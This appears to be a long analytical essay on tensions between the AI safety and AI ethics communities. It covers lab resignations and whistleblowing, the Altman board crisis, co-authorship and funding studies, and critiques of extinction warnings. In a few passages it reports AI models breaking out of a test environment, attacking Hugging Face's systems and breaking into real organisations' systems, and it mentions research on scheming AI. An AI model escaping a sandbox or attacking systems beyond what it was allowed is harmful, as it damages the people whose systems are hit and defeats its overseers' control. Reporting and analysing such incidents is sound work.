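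Hinton later told *Rolling Stone* that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, though he still considered the threat that machines might replace humans as the most intelligent beings more serious. Whittaker's complaint about his absence in 2020 doesn't affect whether he is right about that, but it helps explain why he had little credibility with parts of the AI ethics community, which had seen a powerful colleague stay quiet when his support could have helped.

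### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's structure gave safety advocates a chance to exercise power as well as give advice. A non-profit board controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told an interviewer in June 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who voted to remove him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They gave no examples of what he had done. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft,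 OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Because the directors had explained so little, many outsiders looked for a motive in their associations. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' devotion to the movement could have delayed the benefits of AI. Many news reports described the dispute as a fight between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up.

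There is little evidence that OpenAI's board removed Altman over a disagreement about safety. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for a few days, said that the board had not removed him over any specific safety disagreement. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the directors and given them inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page document he had written for the other directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. According to Toner and Sutskever, the problem was Altman's honesty, which mattered for safety because a board cannot oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it.

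The employees' letter is weak evidence about who was right, because many of the signatories were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Still, the episode hurt safety advocates, who lost two seats on OpenAI's board and gave investors an example of what might happen if such people were allowed to help govern a company again. The directors might have kept more support if they had published even part of their evidence in the first few hours.

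### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and both announced in May 2024 that they were leaving. Sutskever's announcement was polite, but Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. American Bazaar reports that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and soon afterwards formed a safety committee of directors that included Altman.

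As the head of a safety team, Leike was in a good position to know whether it had the computers it needed. Before the end of the month, he joined Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded. His criticism could be seen as helping his next employer, though he could have taken the job without criticising anyone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left OpenAI in April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. His departure drew little attention until *Vox* reported in May on the company's exit contracts. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated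 to be 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to cancel shares. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the threat and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, so Kokotajlo kept his shares. But he had expected to lose them when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still evidence of his sincerity. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had forbidden criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

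The contracts also made it harder for outsiders to judge how many former OpenAI employees had serious complaints. If former employees all have a strong financial reason to keep quiet, whether or not they have complaints, the fact that so few criticise the company is very weak evidence that few have complaints. Before May 2024, someone might have found that fact reassuring.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher on the Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive material. He believed the real reason was a memo warning that foreign spies could easily steal OpenAI's secrets. He had annoyed the company's managers by sending it to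 some directors after a security incident, and he said they later told him that the memo was why they had fired him instead of giving him a warning. He also said he gave up nearly $1 million in equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement.

OpenAI disputed this, saying that it appreciated his concerns but had not dismissed him for them, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, and both could be partly true, since a manager already angry with an employee may punish a minor breach of the rules more harshly. Aschenbrenner later published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting very rapid progress in AI, and started an investment fund with the same name, so his dismissal did not ruin his credibility with investors.

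### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees, four still worked there, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about involved no crime. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish someone who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.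 A company would find that hard to accept, because an employee could sincerely misjudge a risk and give away valuable secrets.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had no particular complaint about his current or former employers and supported the principles in general. His signature adds a different kind of credibility because he was not defending himself in a dispute.

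### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril" partly because of AI. He said that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). His post reached about 1 million views.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that companies might have to "pace the rate of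 AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. By the start of September, it had paused some training and assigned pretraining researchers to security work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

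A week later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced it in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September, California time. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before. He accused them of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff sounded calmer in the press than in private.

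Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any specific misconduct. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said it was not cutting corners on safety. He did not consider current AI a threat to civilisation, but he thought competition would eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks. He suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI begin by agreeing limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and said a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. According to TPT, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who interviewed him said he had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and concluded within months that no private company could do this safely.

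Critics questioned how much Coxon had sacrificed and how much he could have learned in his short time at Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had worked there for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) dates his move from OpenAI to July, which would mean he stayed about two months. He still owned OpenAI shares, which gave him a reason to praise OpenAI, but he criticised it more harshly than Anthropic. His three years at OpenAI also taught him about the industry, even if he knew Anthropic less well. However, he worked in pretraining, so he was better placed to describe how fast models were improving than to judge the newest methods for controlling them.

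Other critics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reads this as an ordinary press embargo. Planned publicity makes the announcement less spontaneous, but someone with a sincere warning would also want people to hear it.

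### Evan Hubinger and the companies' replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied to Coxon's post about staff fears in less than an hour and a half: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. He added that the risk from current models was low.

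Hubinger's estimate was a personal judgement and not especially new. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of an equally terrible outcome from losing control of AI. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is stronger evidence. A company might exaggerate its product's power to attract investors, but it gains much less from telling them it doesn't know how to make the product safe. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing in June, at a possible valuation of nearly $2 trillion, so this was a particularly damaging time for a senior employee to say so.

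Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, said that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving. Saying this is less persuasive than giving up the equity, but his claim can't be tested because nobody can make that trade.

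These replies support Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believed. They are weaker evidence that those beliefs are true, because colleagues who read the same papers and talk to one another do not form their beliefs independently. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim, true or false, more plausible because they keep hearing it.

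Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered questions from the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged the dangers as well as the benefits of AI, and it had already argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate.

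On 12 September, Amodei went further and published an essay calling for a slower pace. He wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said the industry had lied about the risks "for too long".

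Coxon and Amodei still disagreed about what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, while Coxon was open to a temporary ban on improving models. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The agreement did make it harder to dismiss Coxon as an ignorant junior employee. But a chief executive who agrees with a critic about the problem can also defuse much of the criticism and keep control of the response.

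### David Robinson and Yoshua Bengio

David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October after three and a half years at the company. He wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

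Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His argument is easier to examine than a forecast of extinction. A defender of OpenAI could reply that engineers learn things from small failures that they would never discover in a laboratory. That defense depends on the failures staying small, and Robinson had spent years documenting the company's efforts to keep them small.

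OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security. It had recently dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but Bot Mutiny found no reports connecting the dismissals to Robinson's resignation.

On 8 October Bengio published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had already asked colleagues to consider whether "it's happening anyway" was a reason to put their heads down. Enough departures might slow a company or embarrass it into changing. But if only the most careful people left, less careful colleagues would make the decisions, and the public would lose insiders who could confirm or contradict a former employee's story. Coxon's warning gained much of its force from people who had stayed. But they still receive salaries and shares from the companies they describe as dangerous, which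 some listeners will find hard to reconcile with their fears.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay on the same theme, announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

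Anthropic was already moving in this direction before Coxon resigned, so the decision can't simply be credited to Coxon and the other dissenters. Amodei had signed the letter about slowing down in July, and the company had paused some training. The resignations may have encouraged it to go further, or made the decision easier to defend to investors, but nobody has produced evidence of either. Amodei's statement about incidents concerns only the reason for this delay. It does not rule out that the summer's break-ins had made the company more cautious in general.

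People also disagree about how long a slowdown needs to be. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, while Amodei considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

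The delay is still better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the September essay, because a company that falls behind its rivals can lose customers. Sceptics could reasonably ask for a longer delay before changing their minds.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

American federal law protects AI whistleblowers mainly through general rules. Companies may not stop employees from reporting possible violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements did this. The law also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Neither rule helps much if a company is honest with investors but builds something dangerous. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific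 danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Since January 2026 the act has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

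These special protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Robinson might well have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not. The act also gives no special protection to someone who takes a warning straight to a newspaper or social media.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers, former workers and contractors who report through internal channels or to the authorities. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the act, runs an anonymous reporting tool. Workers can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that then punishes them must prove it had another reason. But the directive is of little practical use to most employees in San Francisco. It also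 protects reports of illegal conduct, so a worker who thinks a lawful project is reckless may get no help from it.

None of these laws would clearly have covered Coxon's posts, which contained a general opinion about lawful behaviour. He could speak freely mainly because he had left and no contract stopped him. The laws are more useful to someone who has evidence of a particular danger and wants to keep their job.

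### What explains the differences

The table includes Gebru's departure from Google for comparison. The last column lists what came afterwards, whether or not the person caused it.

| Person | Seniority | Manner of exit | What they gave up | Employer's response | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, 2020 | Co-leader of a research team | Google ended her employment during a dispute | Job and access to Google's systems | Called it a resignation; later apologised for insensitivity | Google revised its review of papers; Gebru founded an institute |
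| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Vice-president and world-famous scientist | Retired | Little money | Thanked him | No policy change that Google linked to his exit |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, 2023 | Board members | Left in the deal to restore Altman | Power over OpenAI | New directors backed Altman | Safety advocates lost influence on the board |
| Jan Leike, 2024 | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | Resigned and joined Anthropic | Senior post | Altman agreed there was more to do | OpenAI broke up the team and formed a safety committee |
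| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Governance researcher | Resigned | Risked about $1.7 million in shares but kept them | Apologised for the contracts | OpenAI released most former staff from their promises |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Junior researcher | OpenAI fired him | Nearly $1 million in equity, by his account | Denied that his warnings were the reason | He published an essay and started a fund |
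| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Resigned and left the industry | Anthropic shares he had not yet earned | Amodei mostly agreed with him | Amodei called for a slower pace |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Head of alignment science | Stayed | Nothing known | Amodei took a similar line in public | Coxon's account became harder to dismiss |
| David Robinson, 2026 | Leader of launch safety reports | Resigned | Job | Said it kept improving safety | No known change |

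Seniority poorly explains how much attention a warning gets. Leike led a team, but his post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's had reached 169 million by 13 September. Sharma, who worked directly on safety, reached about 1 million. Their messages were similar, so content cannot explain much of the gap.

Timing looks like a more promising explanation. By September 2026 the public had read about AI models breaking into real companies, and opposition to data centres had grown in both major American parties. Coxon also had immediate support from senior colleagues, which most earlier dissenters lacked. But his colleagues may have spoken up because the public mood had changed, or because his post was already spreading. The number of views also measures only attention, and many people who saw the post may have thought it ridiculous.

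The difference in how Gebru and Hinton were treated is even harder to explain. Gebru is a Black woman and Hinton is a white man, but he was also much more senior, left voluntarily, praised his employer, spoke after ChatGPT had appeared and warned about a different danger. Any of these differences could have made companies and journalists kinder to him. Aschenbrenner's case suggests that being fired need not destroy someone's credibility, but he is a man, and he wrote about national security and investment, subjects with a wealthy and powerful audience. Race and gender may well have affected how people treated Gebru, but her case and Hinton's alone are not enough to show how much.

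The effects of seniority, timing, content, race, gender and treatment are hard to separate with only nine rows. A statistical model would have to estimate one effect for each of these six explanations, plus a starting level, which makes seven unknown numbers. The explanations also overlap. No row has a woman resigning from an AI company to warn of extinction, or a man leaving one in a dispute about bias, so any estimate for those cases would be a guess.

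The replies to Coxon offer a slightly better comparison, because people at similar companies said similar things within a day. Anna Wang, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Zeteo recorded 2 million views for her post and 40 million for Hubinger's. Thomas's post had 1 million views and one by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had about half a million, so the gap between Wang and Hubinger may not reflect a difference in how people treat women and men. Hubinger was also more senior than Wang, replied about 15 hours earlier and gave a numerical estimate of the chance that everyone would die.

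## Publishing, funding and the question of motive

In research papers, ordinary members of the two communities mostly neither write together nor discuss each other's ideas, although specialisation may explain this just as well as hostility does. Papers are a better guide to ordinary members than famous dissenters, who are few and unusual.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that weren't about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45% used only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and the rest both.

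They then drew a network that connects two authors if they have written a paper together. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the communities counts in each community's figure but only once in the total. Suppose there are 100 collaborations between two safety authors, 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the communities. Then 100 of the 136 collaborations involving a safety author are within one community, as are 77 of the 113 involving an ethics author and 177 of all 213, or 83%. If people ignored community when choosing co-authors, about half of the 213 would be within one community.

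However, this calculation has no category for mixed authors, who make up half of the people in the network, so the 83.1% seems either to leave them out or to count each of them on one side. They are probably the most likely to work across the divide, so the communities may be less separate than that figure suggests.

According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results give this figure for authors instead of papers: 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the communities pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. Most of this concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, whatever they study. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 86.4% of the chains still passed through the top 5%, so the 88.1% figure is weak evidence that the connection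 between the communities is unusually fragile.

Many chains still connected the two communities after Roytburg and Miller removed 100 leading authors, but some readers have overstated the result. The blogger bradleclerc writes in *Closing the Gap* that removing the top 1% of bridging authors leaves the communities "completely disconnected". This claim rests on a figure of zero, which is only the share of the remaining chains that passed through the top 1%. The shuffled networks produced the same figure.

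The distance between authors in the co-authorship network is better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but modest. Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact between the fields, since a safety researcher can learn from an ethics paper without working with the people who wrote it.

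### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers write about the other field. They distinguish four modes:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement means avoiding the substance of the dispute.
- Compartmentalized coexistence means putting the two subjects side by side without connecting them, as when a conference holds separate sessions on fairness and alignment.
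- Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

Their collection had 3,555 papers, split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics half was the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. The safety half combined an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

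Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 for engagement (how directly it discusses the other field's positions) and for integration (how far it brings the two fields' concerns together). A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. The results cover 3,536 papers, excluding 19 that had no full text online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
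|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The scores therefore class 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on bias in mortgage lending would count as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss whether a future AI would resist being switched off.

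The two researchers checked the model's work by scoring 272 papers themselves: the 172 that it had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 of the others. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons in the disputed cases and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were.

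A sample of 100 is also small for checking more than 3,000 disengaged papers. Even if the model had made no mistakes in the sample, it could plausibly have misclassified up to 3% of the rest, or about 100 papers. The finding that engagement is rare would still hold, but the numbers in the smaller categories might be wrong.

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side. This fits Häggström's impression of who attacks whom, but the two halves of the collection aren't equivalent. FAccT and AIES welcome social criticism, while safety researchers can criticize ethicists on a web forum or X instead of in a paper, and the study did not cover those sites.

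The two fields mostly discuss values when they engage with each other. About a third of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust against attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did. An official checking whether anyone from the ethics community has examined a technical safety claim will therefore find little published work.

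### Forums, prizes and close networks

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study money or community life, but they suggested that these may be the main causes of open confrontation. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues had already examined both for the safety community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

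One account begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety research on the community's forums. Eventually the student realises that one community has guided most of these choices and is also influencing companies, journalists and governments. The community gains influence because people like this student join many institutions but continue to read and trust the same sources.

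In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the AI safety community was fairly small but very well funded when her team began its research in 2022. Members did a lot of unpaid work and built quickly on one another's unreviewed posts because they felt the problem was urgent. They also set up their own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. In her view, the community was using such institutions exactly as others always had.

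Criticism on the forums comes quickly, but mostly from people who share the author's assumptions. According to Transformer, the AI Alignment Forum admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told the publication that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they might be of someone recruiting for a religion. Transformer also cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warned that a small group of worried researchers could read too much into a model's behaviour, as researchers who taught sign language to apes had done 50 years earlier.

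Prizes can reward disagreement with a donor as well as agreement. In one contest, Open Philanthropy, the AI safety community's largest donor, gave first prizes of $50,000 each to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect extremely powerful AI within 30 years and to a critique of an evolutionary argument for a sudden loss of control. A $37,500 prize went to an essay that put the chance of AI models becoming deceptive by default below 1%. But Open Philanthropy also set the questions and chose the winners, so the contest was most useful to critics who already framed the issues as it did. Someone who thought the whole subject was a distraction from labour rights would have had little to submit.

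Ethics researchers have also sometimes created friendlier venues for their work. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. They told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that papers criticising power in the AI industry had struggled to find a publisher, and that earlier reviewers had often found them too negative about the computing community. For this issue, the contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors believe that a few wealthy industrialists limit what mainstream computer science journals will print. Some of the papers may also have needed more work, and readers can't tell which explanation is right without the original reviews.

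One remedy would be to make research easier for strangers to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose their funding and that an independent team try to refute any major safety claim. The requirements would be strictest for claims that companies use to justify releasing a model.

### Who pays each community

Public figures on funding are rough. bradleclerc estimates that AI safety received $110 million to $130 million in outside funding in 2024, excluding companies' spending on their own teams. He or she attributes about 60% of this to Open Philanthropy, but the dollar figures in the post, $50 million to $63 million, are closer to half. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has close ties to effective altruism. The next largest donor is a fund backed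 by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Dependence on one donor makes criticism awkward. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the complaint about insularity. Transformer disclosed this in the article, and the fact that it published the article shows that the donor's money doesn't prevent criticism. It is harder to know how many people decide not to criticise a donor they may need next year.

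For much of 2022 the safety community had a second very rich patron. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed the FTX Future Fund. The fund gave grants to many organisations and individuals interested in existential risk. Some of the grants went to computer science professors, who used the money to buy time away from teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix that such professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it. FTX went bankrupt that November, the Future Fund closed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

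The FTX scandal gave critics an obvious reason to distrust effective altruism's judgement, but it had much less effect on the influence of AI safety. Ahmed had asked her colleagues whether their study would still be worthwhile if the community dissolved within a year, but by 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the month FTX collapsed, and the sudden interest in AI may have more than made up for the damage.

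Ethics researchers have relied on many smaller sources, including universities, government agencies and progressive foundations. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started with $3.7 million. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. Its average of $100 million a year is somewhat less than the $130 million that a post by bradleclerc expected Open Philanthropy to spend on AI safety in 2025. In the same post, bradleclerc describes the programme as about four times Open Philanthropy's yearly safety spending, but this compares a five-year total with a single year. Humanity AI also covers education, culture and the economy, so only part of the money will pay for the kind of research that AI ethics conferences publish.

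These donors may keep the communities apart without intending to. bradleclerc imagines a researcher who wants to use interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to find out how a model represents race. A safety funder might consider the proposal too concerned with social justice, while a progressive foundation might not understand the method. bradleclerc also notes that each side's main criticism of the other is also an argument for its own grants. This is plausible, but it is inferred from incentives, and records of rejected applications would be better evidence.

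### Corporate money and ethics washing

Technology companies fund both communities, mostly by employing their members but also by paying for outside work. In 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million to start an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. FAccT accepted sponsorship from Google until 2021, when it suspended the arrangement after Google dismissed Mitchell. The academic study of the divide also has industry ties. Kasirzadeh works at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, and had a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

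None of this proves that the research is biased. To show ethics washing, a critic needs evidence that a company gained a better reputation from the work and ignored its conclusions. Google's treatment of Gebru comes close, since the company promoted her research and then tried to make her withdraw a paper. But the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed did sometimes change products. An ethics programme can both improve a few products and help a company avoid stricter rules.

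AI safety has an equivalent, which critics call "safetywashing". In a 2024 paper that bradleclerc discusses, Richard Ren and colleagues found that several tests presented as measures of safety mainly measured a model's general ability. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. According to bradleclerc, ethics researchers took the finding as proof that safety research is done for show, while safety researchers took it as a reason to design better tests.

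Corporate money can also keep research from being published or even started. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting certain projects. Another former researcher there said that claims about the benefits of AI faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its dangers. This counts against the view that companies regard warnings about AI as free advertising, because they would then normally make such warnings easier to publish.

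### The case against extinction warnings

Critics accuse AI companies of using extinction warnings to sell products, distract the public or capture regulators. These accusations intensified after Coxon resigned in September 2026.

Some critics see warnings of human extinction as marketing, because they imply that a technology able to destroy humanity can do almost anything else. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour adds in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who give them are also claiming that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on the public.

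This argument is stronger when the danger lies in the future. An AI company that warns about a future model can keep selling its current one, and may even attract investors who want a share of what comes next, whereas a carmaker that admits its brakes fail will lose customers immediately. Hubinger's warning was of this kind, since he called the risk from current models low.

In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of regulatory capture, saying they invoke unproven dangers to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over the rules. A fixed cost is enough to put smaller firms at a disadvantage. Suppose a new law requires safety tests that cost each developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. The large company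 might welcome the law even if the tests prevented no accidents.

The distraction claim concerns both attention and money. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press is obsessed with an imaginary apocalypse while America's public-interest regulators have stopped functioning. Experiments and news counts, discussed later, can test the claim about attention. The evidence for the claim about money is fairly weak, because safety and ethics have mostly drawn on different donors, and the foundations announced their $500 million after existential risk had become a mainstream subject. Public research budgets are a better place to look for a conflict. Ahmed mentions pools of about $20 million for AI safety work at America's National Science Foundation, which could have gone to something else.

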